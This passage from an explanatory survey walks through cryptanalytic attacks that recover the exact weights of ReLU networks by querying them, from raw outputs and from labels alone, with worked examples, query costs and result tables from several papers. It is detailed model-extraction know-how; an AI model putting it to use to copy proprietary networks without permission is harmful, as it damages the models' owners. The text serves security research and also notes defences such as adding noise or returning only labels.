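In a deeper network, the kinks in the output along a line of inputs come from neurons in different layers, and the copier does not know which layer each kink comes from. Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*, proved that the outputs of a deep ReLU network often determine its architecture, weights and biases. Their method uses the shapes of the boundaries where the slope changes.

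The critical points of a first-layer neuron form a flat surface, or a straight line if there are two inputs. A deeper neuron's critical points form a surface that bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's surface. Suppose the example's two neurons, with outputs h₁ and h₂, feed a neuron in a second hidden layer with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 2. Where only the first neuron is active, the second-layer neuron's critical points lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. Where both are active, the x₂ terms cancel, and the critical points lie on the vertical line x₁ = 7/3. The two pieces meet in a corner at (7/3, 5/3), where the second neuron switches on.

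Rolnick and Kording's proof covers deep networks, but Carlini and colleagues report that their implementation recovered at most the first two layers and needed tens to hundreds of millions of queries. Carlini and colleagues' attack sorts the kinks by layer with fewer queries. It runs the first-layer calculation at every kink, as if all of them belonged to that layer. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weight ratios, but two from the same deeper neuron usually give different ones. In the example, the second-layer neuron would give 2 : −1 on one side of the corner and 3 : 0 on the other. Ratios that keep recurring therefore belong to the first layer. For a network with N neurons in total, the copier needs well over N·log N kinks to be likely to find each neuron at least twice.

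Once the copier has recovered the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs for any input and move on to the second layer. It can no longer change the layer's inputs one at a time, because they are the outputs of first-layer neurons. Instead, it takes small steps in random directions from a critical point, calculates how the first layer's outputs change, and measures the change in slope. Each step gives one linear equation in the unknown weights.

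At any one critical point, however, about half of the previous layer's neurons output zero, and the equations cannot reveal the weights on those connections. Carlini and colleagues therefore combine partial weight vectors from several critical points of the same neuron. Suppose the neuron reads four others, and two critical points each reveal three of its weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
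|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical point A | 2 | −1 | unknown | 4 |
| Critical point B | unknown | 3 | 6 | −12 |
| B divided by −3 | unknown | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Merged | 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Each partial vector has its own unknown scale. Dividing B by −3 makes both weight 2 and weight 4 match those of the other vector, which suggests that the two points belong to the same neuron. If the two weights required different factors, the points would belong to different neurons. One shared weight would not be enough to tell, because some factor always makes two nonzero numbers match.

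Small measurement errors make exact matches rare, so the attack links two partial vectors if enough of their entries agree to within about 10⁻⁵. It treats each linked group as one neuron. To find the scaling factor between two vectors, it takes the median of the ratios between their entries, so one bad entry has little effect.

### Keeping small errors from growing

Carlini and colleagues found that rounding errors in the measured slopes limited the first layer's weights to about 20 bits of precision, an error of roughly one in a million. The error grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer. This can make a third layer impossible to recover, because the copier's calculated hidden outputs are too far from the real ones.

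Their solution is to improve each layer before moving on to the next. The copier uses the approximate weights to predict where a neuron has other critical points, then searches near each prediction for the real one. Suppose the copier has recovered the example's first neuron as weights (2, −0.999) and bias −1.001. These values fit the critical point at (1, 1), and they predict another at (6, 11.01). A search along a short line through that point finds the real kink at (6, 11). An error of 0.001 in the weight has produced a displacement of 0.01, which is easier to measure. Keeping the first weight at 2 and calling the other w, the two critical points give

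2 + w + b = 0 and 12 + 11w + b = 0

so w = −1 and b = −1, which are the correct values.

A real neuron has many weights, so the copier needs many such points. The copier can predict these points without queries but needs queries to find the real kinks. Some searches find a kink that belongs to a different neuron. A shorter search line makes this less likely but misses the right kink more often. Carlini and colleagues chose a length at which about half the searches failed. They fitted the weights with a method that tolerates wrong points, and kept the old weights if the fit still failed. This step reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better.

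### Results and assumptions

Carlini and colleagues reported results for six networks and compared their attack with earlier attacks on four of them. They used Jagielski and colleagues' attack for the two networks with one hidden layer, and Rolnick and Kording's for the 10-10-10-1 and 10-20-20-1 networks. The "Typical error" column gives an error bound that held for all but one in a billion inputs.

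| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Typical error | Worst-case error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | earlier | 2^18.2 | 2^3.2 | 2^4.5 | 2^−1.7 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | new | 2^19.2 | 2^−28.8 | 2^−27.4 | 2^−30.2 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | earlier | 2^20.2 | 2^4.8 | 2^5.1 | 2^−1.8 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | new | 2^21.5 | 2^−26.4 | 2^−24.7 | 2^−29.4 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | earlier | 2^22 | 2^−10.3 | 2^−3.4 | 2^−12 |
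| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | new | 2^16.0 | 2^−42.7 | 2^−37.98 | 2^−36 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | earlier | 2^25 | failed | failed | failed |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | new | 2^17.1 | 2^−44.6 | 2^−38.7 | 2^−37 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | new | 2^17.8 | 2^−31.7 | 2^−23.4 | 2^−27.1 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | new | 2^18.5 | 2^−45.5 | 2^−40.4 | 2^−39.7 |

The 100-fold reduction in queries claimed in the paper's abstract applies only to the deeper networks. The new attack used 64 times fewer queries than the earlier attack on the 10-10-10-1 network and about 240 times fewer on the 10-20-20-1 network, which the earlier attack failed to copy in ten attempts. On the networks with one hidden layer, the new attack used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as the earlier one.

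Precision improved much more. For the 784-128-1 network, the worst-case error fell from about 34 to about 0.00000004. An error of 34 is compatible with the near-perfect fidelity that Jagielski and colleagues reported, because fidelity measures only how often the top label matches on test images. The worst-case error bounds the difference in output over all the inputs considered, and a few badly wrong weights can make it very large.

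The worst-case figures are upper bounds that Carlini and colleagues calculated from the true weights, not the largest errors they observed. Someone copying a network in practice would not have those weights and would have to compare outputs on sample inputs instead.

The new attack needed more queries per weight on deeper networks. It used 24 to 30 on the networks with one hidden layer, but about 310 on the 10-10-10-1 network and 92 on the 80-40-20-1 network. The largest of the deeper networks had only 4,020 weights, so these results do not show that the attack would work on a deep network of practical size.

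The attack relies on several assumptions:

- The copier knows the target's architecture.
- The copier can send any real numbers as inputs.
- The target calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and returns its raw outputs without rounding or added noise.
- Every activation is a ReLU.

Some of these assumptions are hard to satisfy outside a laboratory. For example, an image service that accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel does not allow the tiny input changes needed to measure slopes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack. They believed later work could relax many of their assumptions, and regarded as fundamental only the assumption that the activation is made of straight pieces, as ReLU is. With a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, the slope changes gradually everywhere, so there are no kinks to find.

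## How many queries does an exact copy of a deeper network take?

In experiments published in 2025, copying two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, took about 300 million and 930 million queries, and the copies were reliable on only about three-quarters of the inputs considered. The 2020 attack needed about 3 million queries for a network with more weights but a single hidden layer. Deeper networks also take more computation to copy, and until 2023 this was the obstacle that worried researchers most.

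### Why the signs took exponential time

The sign test that changes one neuron's pre-activation while keeping the others fixed requires full control over the layer's inputs, and the copier loses this control in deeper layers. If only ten neurons in some layer are active at an input, a small step away from that input can change only ten of the layer's outputs. Every change in the later layers is then a combination of those ten changes.

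*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Small changes to the input could move the first layer's outputs in 127 independent directions on average. This fell to 80 in the second layer and settled at 68 from the fourth onwards. With only 68 directions for 256 neurons, the copier cannot change one neuron's output without changing others.

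For such layers, the 2020 attack had to fall back on trying every combination of signs. This takes no extra queries, but 256 neurons have 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷.

### Signs without guessing

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the guessing with polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows roughly as a fixed power of the layer sizes. One of them, SOE (for "system of equations"), expresses the target's slope as a weighted sum of the layer's signatures. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the slope, so its coefficient is zero.

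The earlier two-neuron target, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4), has signatures (2, −1) and (1, 1). Three queries at and near (3, 0) give a slope of (6, −3), so the copier solves

c₁·(2, −1) + c₂·(1, 1) = (6, −3)

and gets c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 0. The second neuron must be inactive at (3, 0). With weights (1, 1) and bias −4, its pre-activation there is −1, so the sign is right. The reversed weights (−1, −1) and bias 4 would give 1, and the copier would know to flip them.

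For a layer of n neurons, SOE takes n + 1 queries and finds all their signs at once. But it needs n independent equations. The copier can usually get these only in the first two hidden layers, by choosing an input at which every first-layer neuron is active.

Deeper layers need a statistical method, the neuron wiggle, to find which side of a neuron's critical point is active. Starting from the critical point, the copier moves the layer's inputs a short way in each direction along the neuron's weight vector, or as close to it as the available directions allow. This changes the neuron's pre-activation much more than those of most other neurons. ReLU lets the change through only on the active side, so the side with the larger change in output is probably the active one.

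The other neurons can make this comparison give the wrong answer. Suppose a step towards the active side changes the output by 3 through the chosen neuron and by 1 through all the others. The output then changes by 4 on that side and by −1 on the other, and the copier correctly picks the side with the larger change. If the others contribute −2 instead, the changes are 1 and 2, and the copier picks the wrong side. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeated the test at 200 critical points per neuron and took the majority result. They call the share of tests that agree with the majority the confidence level. Each test takes three queries, or 600 per neuron, in addition to the queries needed to find the critical points.

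Each neuron in the last hidden layer feeds the output through a weight that is the same at every input, so repeating the wiggle at other inputs does not average out the effect of an unlucky weight. The copier can instead measure these fixed weights at the kinks and solve another set of linear equations to find the signs.

### What the CIFAR-10 experiment ran

The CIFAR-10 network had 1,249,802 parameters and classified 52.49% of test images correctly, which is typical of fully connected networks on this task. The equation methods recovered every sign in layers 1, 2 and 8. In layers 3 to 7, the wiggle method got three of the 1,280 signs wrong, all in layer 7 and all with low confidence. For one of the three, 105 of the 200 tests gave the wrong sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that testing more critical points would correct such errors.

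They ran only the sign recovery and assumed that the copier already had every signature, so they did not copy the whole network. The running time of about half an hour is a projection from the average time for one sign, 234 seconds. At that rate, a computer with 256 processor cores could finish a layer in about 4 minutes and all eight layers in about 32. Handling the neurons of layers 3 to 7 one after another would take about 87 hours.

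Foerster and colleagues implemented both stages in *Beyond slow signs in high-fidelity model extraction* (2024). *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found the signatures to be the main practical obstacle. Their target had 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. The first layer took 2 hours 46 minutes and about 5.4 million queries, and the second took under 8 minutes and about 530,000 queries. After 36 hours on the fourth layer, they had recovered only 6 of its 16 neurons. After the same time on the eighth, they had recovered none, even though they assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers.

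Foerster and colleagues also found that testing more critical points often failed to raise confidence in doubtful signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had warned that the wiggle might not suit narrow layers, where weight vectors are more likely to point in similar directions, so that a step meant for one neuron moves others too. Foerster and colleagues went back to trying every combination of signs for neurons whose confidence was below 0.75, which makes the running time exponential again if there are many such neurons. Improving the precision of the weights took 33 times as long as finding the signatures, and they advised against it, even though errors in one layer make the next harder to recover.

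### Too few equations

Liu and colleagues traced the failure in deeper layers partly to a shortage of equations. Each small step from a neuron's critical point gives one equation in that neuron's weights on the previous layer's active neurons. Suppose three neurons are active in that layer but only two in the layer before it. All changes in the three outputs then come from two numbers, so the copier gets at most two independent equations for three weights, however many steps it takes. The 2020 method produced wrong signatures in such cases.

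A single earlier layer with too few active neurons is enough to cause this, so the problem grows with depth. If each earlier layer independently had a 64% chance of having enough active neurons, three layers would all have enough 26% of the time, and seven only 4%. In the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a system with a unique solution.

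The copier can solve this by combining critical points. Suppose a neuron's weights are (2, −1, 3). At critical point A, the copier learns that w₁ + w₃ = 5 and w₂ + w₃ = 2, so the weights must have the form (5 − t, 2 − t, t). At critical point B, it learns that they are an unknown multiple of (s, 1 − s, 3) for some s. Only (2, −1, 3) fits both forms.

Such a match does not prove that A and B belong to the same neuron, because with three equations and three unknowns (s, t and the multiple), almost any two points would give a solution. Liu and colleagues therefore accept a match only when there are more equations than unknowns, since points from different neurons then almost never fit. This let them use at least 90% of the critical points in the layer they were attacking.

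### Kinks from later layers

A signature found at several critical points can belong to a deeper neuron, although the 2020 attack assumed it must belong to the layer being recovered. In the earlier example, the critical points of a second-layer neuron included part of the line x₁ = 7/3. A copier who mistakes this neuron for a first-layer one gets the ratio 3 : 0 at each of those points, although no first-layer neuron has those weights. A deeper neuron gives the same signature at any two of its critical points where the same neurons are active in the layers between.

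Liu and colleagues remove these false neurons by using the fact that a deeper neuron's critical surface bends. They extend the flat surface implied by a kink to 100 places where it should meet the surfaces of known neurons, and query the target there. If the kink is missing from any of these places, the surface has bent at a neuron they have not yet recovered, so the surface belongs to a neuron in a later layer. Some deeper neurons pass this test, so the attack also discards groups with few critical points and groups that match many points already assigned to later layers.

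False neurons are rarer in wide networks, which divide the input space into so many regions that two critical points seldom share the same pattern of active neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons each, 100,000 critical points produced 189 groups of more than two points, and only three groups came from later layers. However, only about 12% of the points belonged to the fourth layer, and comparing so many points takes a lot of computing.

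Liu and colleagues combine the wiggle with SOE to find the signs. They use the wiggle to identify neurons that are almost certainly inactive at some input, then drop those neurons' coefficients from the equations. With 256 neurons and 68 independent equations, they would have to drop 188 coefficients. They can often reduce that number by adding equations from nearby regions where different neurons are active in the earlier layers but the same neurons are active in the later ones. On the 2023 CIFAR-10 network, again with the earlier layers already known, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong and the combined method got none wrong.

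### Weights that the kinks do not reveal

Some weights affect the output but have no effect at any critical point of their neuron. Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons in one layer that compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 5). A neuron in the next layer has pre-activation h₁ + 2h₂ − 1. It switches on at x = 1 and stays on, so it has only one critical point. At that point h₂ is zero, so the kink does not depend on the weight of 2, although that weight affects the output for every x above 5. If the weight were −2, the pre-activation would return to zero at x = 9, and the weight could be recovered from the kink there.

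Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. They call a weight query-intensive if it affects some critical point but the search has not yet found one. When they raised the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 per layer in the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the number of missing query-intensive weights fell from 11 to 5, but all 8 unreachable weights stayed missing.

"Unreachable" means that this method cannot recover the weight. In the example, the weight of 2 changes the slope beyond x = 5, so other queries could still reveal it. Ito and colleagues, who work from labels, use critical points in the next layer to fill in missing weights.

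### How much the complete attacks recovered

Liu and colleagues ran their attack from start to finish on three trained networks, using only queries and knowledge of the architecture. The table compares these runs with the earlier ones. Its percentages count only effective weights, those that can affect the output somewhere in the input region considered, and its query totals are rounded.

| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Time | Recovered | From queries alone? |
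|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 inputs, 1 layer of 128 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 3 million | under 1 hour | all weights | yes |
| 3,072 inputs, 8 layers of 256 | 1.25 million | Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 770,000, plus finding critical points | 32 minutes on 256 cores (projected) | signs only | no, signatures assumed |
| 784 inputs, 8 layers of 16 | 14,352 | Foerster and colleagues | 5.9 million for layers 1 and 2 | over 36 hours on layer 4 | layers 1 to 3, part of layer 4 | no, earlier layers assumed |
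| 784 inputs, 8 layers of 16 | 14,352 | Liu and colleagues | 370 million | 11 hours 17 minutes | 99.82% | no, earlier layers assumed |
| 784 inputs, 8 layers of 8 | 6,728 | Liu and colleagues | 300 million | 1 hour 47 minutes | 99.68% | yes |
| 3,072 inputs, 8 layers of 8 | 25,104 | Liu and colleagues | 930 million | 19 hours 31 minutes | 99.90% | yes |
| 784 inputs, 8 layers of 16 | 14,352 | Liu and colleagues | 590 million | over 8 hours | stopped in layer 7 | yes |

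The percentages overstate how good the copies were. In the smallest network, 6,272 of the 6,728 weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The copy lacked only about 21 effective weights, all in layers 5 to 8, but at least one of them mattered on a quarter of the inputs. A single unreachable weight in layer 7 mattered on 11% of the inputs.

On the other three-quarters, the copy's outputs were within 0.003% of the target's. For the network with 3,072 inputs, the error was at most 0.036% on 74% of inputs. Liu and colleagues considered inputs whose coordinates all lay between −1,000 and 1,000. Almost all such inputs are noise, so the results do not show how often the copies would agree with their targets on digits or photographs.

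The third run failed in layer 7, where the attack recovered only 12 of 16 signatures and recovered those imprecisely. When Liu and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers, the same method recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer after the third. They name rounding errors as the main limit on complete attacks. More queries alone may not solve this, because errors in earlier layers carry over into later ones.

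### Query cost and computing cost

The copy of the smallest network took about 44,000 queries per weight, compared with 92 for the 80-40-20-1 network in 2020. Over 90% of the queries went to the layers after the first, which contain less than 7% of the weights. Part of the increase is deliberate, because the attack collects thousands of critical points per layer at the start and reuses them to filter out false neurons and improve precision, which saves computing time later.

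The whole run took less than two hours on a desktop processor, at an average of about 46,000 queries per second. An online service that answered 100 queries per second would need 34 days to answer them all. At one dollar per thousand queries, the lower of the two prices in *Knockoff Nets*, they would cost about $300,000. For the 2020 attack on a wide, deep network, by contrast, the queries would have been affordable, but the search for the signs would have been impossible.

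### Other activations and unknown architectures

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended raw-output extraction to PReLU, an activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. The output still has kinks, so the principle behind signature recovery still works. But the earlier sign tests need one side of the kink to block changes, and PReLU only weakens those changes.

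A neuron's sign and slope are connected, because a neuron with slope 0.25 can be replaced by a reversed neuron with slope 4 if its outgoing weights are multiplied by −0.25. Chen and colleagues assume that all slopes lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the reversed version. They recover sign and slope together. One of their methods does this by comparing the target's linear formulas on the two sides of a kink.

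They also adapted the attack to score access and found that the number of top scores the target returned made little difference. Their experiments, which included networks trained on MNIST, each needed only one processor core. They also found that this kind of signature recovery does not work on highly expansive networks, in which layers are much wider than the ones that feed them. The same limit applies to ReLU networks.

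Shen and colleagues removed the assumption that the copier knows the architecture. The copier can see the input and output sizes from the queries, so it has to find only the number and widths of the hidden layers. The attack starts with a guess of 1 for the width of the first hidden layer, runs part of the extraction, and raises the guess by one each time until the results fit.

If the copier guesses too large a width for a layer, the error shows up in the next layer. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons and the copier guesses 20. The target doesn't contain the four extra neurons, so the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly four zeros. The sign test also checks the width, by comparing the target's output at a chosen input with its outputs at two others, one on each side. If the width is right, exactly one of the two matches, because the neuron being tested is inactive on one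 side. If the guess is too low, neither matches.

The copier also has to know when to stop extracting layers. Only the last hidden layer has neurons that feed the output with fixed weights, so the copier can recognise it by checking that those weights stay the same at several inputs. Shen and colleagues report complete extractions of a range of fully connected ReLU networks, including some with layers wider than their inputs.

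There is less evidence for other kinds of network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues state that their attack applies unchanged to convolutional networks, but did not test this. Liu, Ma and colleagues' 2026 work on convolutional networks recovered the layout of convolutional layers from raw outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues left transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as an open problem. They listed text inputs as a separate difficulty, because a copier cannot change a word by a tiny amount and measure the slope.

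## Can an exact copy be made from labels alone?

A copier can recover almost all the weights of a small trained network from labels alone, but doing so takes billions of queries. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues copied networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, using about 5.3 billion queries for each. Networks with six such layers took about 106 billion. The copies gave the same labels as their targets on 98.5 to 100% of random inputs.

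The attack has the same stages as extraction from raw outputs, but labels don't show the slope of the output, so the copier has to use the shape of the decision boundary instead. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a neuron's critical points. A point on such a bend is an intersection point, which some researchers call a dual point.

### Following the boundary to a bend

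Suppose the earlier two-neuron network returns only a label, "yes" if f(x) is above 3 and "no" otherwise:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4)

The label at (0, 1) is "no" and the label at (2, 1) is "yes". A binary search between them finds a boundary point at (1.5, 1).

The copier next measures the boundary's normal, the vector perpendicular to it. Raising x₁ by 0.01 moves the point off the boundary, and the copier finds by a second binary search that raising x₂ by 0.02 returns the point to the boundary. A change in x₁ therefore has twice the effect of the same change in x₂, in the opposite direction, so the normal is (2, −1) up to scale.

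The copier can walk along the boundary in the direction (1, 2), querying points just to either side of the predicted line. At (1.8, 1.6) the two sides still have different labels. At (2.2, 2.4) both are "no", because the boundary bends at (2, 2), where the second neuron switches on. Another search finds the boundary at (2.4, 2.5), and the same measurement there gives the normal (5, −4). The two straight pieces meet at (2, 2).

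With raw outputs, the copier could subtract (6, −3) from (5, −4) to get the second neuron's signature, (−1, −1). From labels, the copier learns only the direction of each slope, not its length, so it has (2, −1) in place of (6, −3). Subtracting that from (5, −4) gives the wrong answer, (3, −3), so a single bend is not enough to recover a signature.

### What one direction costs

For a target with 784 inputs, measuring one normal takes 783 binary searches. Ito and colleagues describe the same procedure as in the example. The copier moves one coordinate slightly, then uses a binary search to find how far each of the other 783 would have to move to return to the boundary. At 50 queries per search, which gives nearly the full precision of a 64-bit number, one normal takes about 39,000 queries, compared with 785 for measuring a slope from raw outputs.

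The copier needs a normal on each side of every bend, which takes about 78,000 queries per intersection point. The September 2026 experiments used an average of about 265,000 queries per point, including those needed to find the boundary and walk along it until it bends.

### From two bends to a signature

With three inputs, the decision boundary is a surface made of flat pieces, and a bend is a fold along a line. The fold lies on the critical surface of the neuron that caused it, so the neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to the fold. Many directions are perpendicular to a single line, but a second fold from the same neuron usually leaves only one possible direction.

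Suppose a first-layer neuron causes one fold that runs in the direction (0, −3, 2) and another that runs in the direction (3, 0, −1). Its weights must satisfy

−3w₂ + 2w₃ = 0 and 3w₁ − w₃ = 0

so they are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. If the first fold passes through (1, 1, 1), the pre-activation must be zero there, which makes the bias −6 for weights (1, 2, 3).

The copier must first confirm that both folds come from the same neuron. With 784 inputs, a fold has 782 dimensions and a first-layer neuron's critical surface has 783. Two folds on the same critical surface therefore span at most 783 dimensions together, while folds from different neurons usually span all 784. Ito and colleagues also check that the line between the folds lies in the same surface.

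A deeper neuron's critical surface bends in the network's input space, but it is flat in the space of its own layer's inputs. Once the copier has recovered the earlier layers, it can map the surface into that space and use the same method.

### From exponential to polynomial time

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) note in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that Chen and colleagues' exponential-time 2024 attack applied only to limited models. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues then introduced the method of intersection points and a polynomial-time test for signs.

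In the label-only sign test, the copier starts at an intersection point and walks along the decision boundary in two opposite directions. As in the neuron wiggle, ReLU blocks the neuron's changes on the inactive side, so a later-layer neuron tends to switch after a shorter walk on the active side. The copier again takes a majority vote, over about 100 intersection points for a first-layer neuron and about 1,000 for a deeper one.

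This is hard with labels alone. The copier doesn't know in advance how far to walk, and small errors in the measured normal can look like bends. If a real bend comes from an earlier layer, the copier has to measure a new normal before continuing, which takes tens of thousands of queries. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues avoided these difficulties in their tests on trained networks by reading the neurons' states directly and calculating the normals from the weights.

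They also left out the time needed to group the intersection points by neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* quotes their explanation that comparing a million points with one another would take "weeks of computation".

### Neurons that never switch off

The polynomial running time depends on finding intersection points for every neuron. Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that finding them all becomes unrealistic in deep networks, because some neurons are active on almost every input. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had noticed such neurons but considered them rare.

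In the two-neuron classifier, for example, f(x) is 0 or less wherever the first neuron is inactive. The boundary is at f(x) = 3, so this neuron is active along the whole boundary and never causes a bend.

Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then recorded how often each neuron was active on random Gaussian inputs. The probability that each layer's most one-sided neurons switched fell exponentially with depth. The researchers also collected a million intersection points and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. By that formula, a neuron active on half of inputs has about 250,000 times as many intersection points as one inactive on only one input in a million.

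They conclude that label-only extraction does not always take polynomial time. Their evidence concerns searches that start from random inputs, so it doesn't rule out a better way of finding the rare points.

The copier can leave out a neuron that is never active, because it contributes nothing, but an always-active neuron affects the next layer on every input. If the copier omits an always-active neuron, the signatures in the next layer are slightly wrong, and collecting more intersection points eventually stops reducing the error. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but a copier can't choose the target's width.

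To recover these neurons, Ito and colleagues propose cross-layer extraction. ReLU never changes the output of an always-active neuron, so the neuron is just a linear formula that the copier can merge into the next layer. Suppose the copier has recovered a layer with outputs z₁ and z₂, neither of which can be negative. The next layer contains two neurons:

- h = ReLU(z₁ − z₂), which the copier has recovered
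- p = 2z₁ + z₂ + 10, which is always active and still unknown

A neuron in the next layer has pre-activation 4h − p + 11, which equals 4h − 2z₁ − z₂ + 1. The copier can calculate h, z₁ and z₂ at each of this neuron's intersection points. Treating all three as inputs, it recovers the ratio of their weights, 4 : −2 : −1. The last two numbers give the always-active neuron's weights, 2 and 1, up to a common factor. The copier doesn't need that neuron's sign or bias, because the copy needs no ReLU there and the constants combine into the next neuron's bias.

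The method needs some intersection points where h is active and some where it is inactive. Otherwise h is a linear formula in z₁ and z₂, and the copier cannot separate the contribution of h from theirs. Grouping also becomes slower, because comparing two intersection points is no longer reliable. In tests on MNIST networks, recognising a common neuron took three points in layers of 128 or 256 neurons and four in layers of 64.

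If a layer has several always-active neurons, the copier can learn only a weighted sum of their weight vectors from each later neuron. With enough of these sums, the copier can still reproduce the layer's effect without separating the original neurons. In a layer with 13 always-active neurons, the method identified the right number and recovered the space spanned by their weights almost exactly. These tests assumed that the copier could locate intersection points without error.

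The resulting copy is correct only on inputs where the always-active neurons stay active and the omitted ones stay inactive. If there are 15 such neurons, and each changes state on at most one input in a billion, the copy can be wrong on at most 15 inputs in a billion. The copy therefore has extremely high fidelity, but it is not functionally equivalent to the original network.

### Grouping the intersection points faster

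The August 2026 paper *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* reduces the work of grouping. The original test compares about 2d vectors for each pair of intersection points, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The new test compares only four, the two normals at each point.

The slopes on the two sides of a bend differ by a multiple of the neuron's signature, so the signature lies in the plane spanned by the two normals. If two bends come from the same neuron, their planes share the line along the signature. The four normals then span only three dimensions, whereas normals from different neurons usually span four.

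An even faster method estimates a signature from each bend separately and checks whether the estimates are nearly parallel. It grouped 2,000 intersection points in about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the original test.

The researchers then recovered signatures from labels alone, without access to the targets' internals. One target was a fully connected MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Another was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

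| Part recovered | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 1 | 21 million | 0.05 |
| Fully connected network, layer 2 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| Fully connected network, layer 3 (26 of 64 neurons) | 4.9 billion | 6.6 |
| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 |

Convolution makes grouping easier because a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so bends caused by different neurons can help determine the same weights. An earlier attack on LeNet-5 that used raw outputs needed about 164 million queries, and the label-only attack needed about 13 times as many.

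### More reliable signs

*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the boundary-walking test for signs is barely better than guessing in deep layers. In layers 3 to 7 of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, only about 53% of the votes were correct. At that rate, even a majority of 200 independent votes would give the wrong sign about one time in five.

As with raw outputs, doubtful signs can make the running time exponential again. In layer 7, the test got nine of the 64 signs wrong, and one of those nine was its 20th most confident result. To be sure of correcting it, the copier would have to try every combination of signs for the 45 neurons ranked 20th or lower, about 35 trillion in all.

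Tang and colleagues instead compare the normals on the two sides of each bend. On the active side, the slope includes the neuron's own contribution as well as the other neurons', so it is usually longer. The copier can't measure these lengths from labels but can compare angles. The two slopes differ only along the signature, so the longer one makes a smaller angle with either the signature or its opposite.

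In the two-neuron example, the signature is (1, 1). It makes an angle of about 72° with the normal (2, −1) and about 84° with (5, −4), so the vote goes to the (2, −1) side. The vote is wrong because the second neuron's outgoing weight of −1 partly cancels the first neuron's contribution. If that weight were +1, the active side would have the normal (7, −2), which makes an angle of about 61° with the signature, and the vote would be right. In a network with many neurons, such cancellations are less likely to decide the result, and the copier can combine votes from many bends.

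About 70% of these votes were correct in the deep layers of the CIFAR-10 network. A few signs were still wrong, mostly those with low confidence. Tang and colleagues resolved them with a label-only version of the equation method SOE, which Canales-Martínez and Santos had introduced in 2025. On its own, that version usually works only in the first hidden layer.

Together, the two methods recovered all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in a smaller MNIST network. The MNIST experiment took about 440 million queries. For CIFAR-10, the researchers calculated the normals from the target's parameters and estimated that measuring them would take about 2.4 billion queries. In both experiments, the researchers assumed that the copier already knew the earlier layers and the signatures of the layer under attack.

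Ito and colleagues also compare these angles in their September 2026 attack. They correct for the way earlier layers distort directions and for the tendency of a trained layer's weight vectors to cluster. The test needs no extra queries, because the copier has already measured the normals to find the signatures.

They estimate that about 50 intersection points per neuron should be enough. In a layer of d neurons, the squared cosine of the corrected angle should average about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. The difference of 4/d is smaller than the typical scatter of a single comparison, about 9/d. Averaging N comparisons divides the scatter by √N, so the difference reaches three standard errors at N ≈ 45.

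On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the test got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5, while boundary walking got 337 right from the same intersection points. Ito and colleagues could correct the last four signs with an exact check. The normal on the inactive side is a combination of other neurons' signatures, and the normal on the active side also includes the signature of the neuron under test. In the first layer, the 127 other signatures cannot span all 784 input dimensions, so the copier can usually tell the two sides apart at a single bend. In deeper layers, the check becomes possible once the copier knows most of the signs.

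### A complete attack on trained networks

Ito and colleagues then ran every stage using only labels. Their target networks had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and ten outputs. The copier knew the architecture and could send any real numbers as inputs. The researchers tested each copy on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise.

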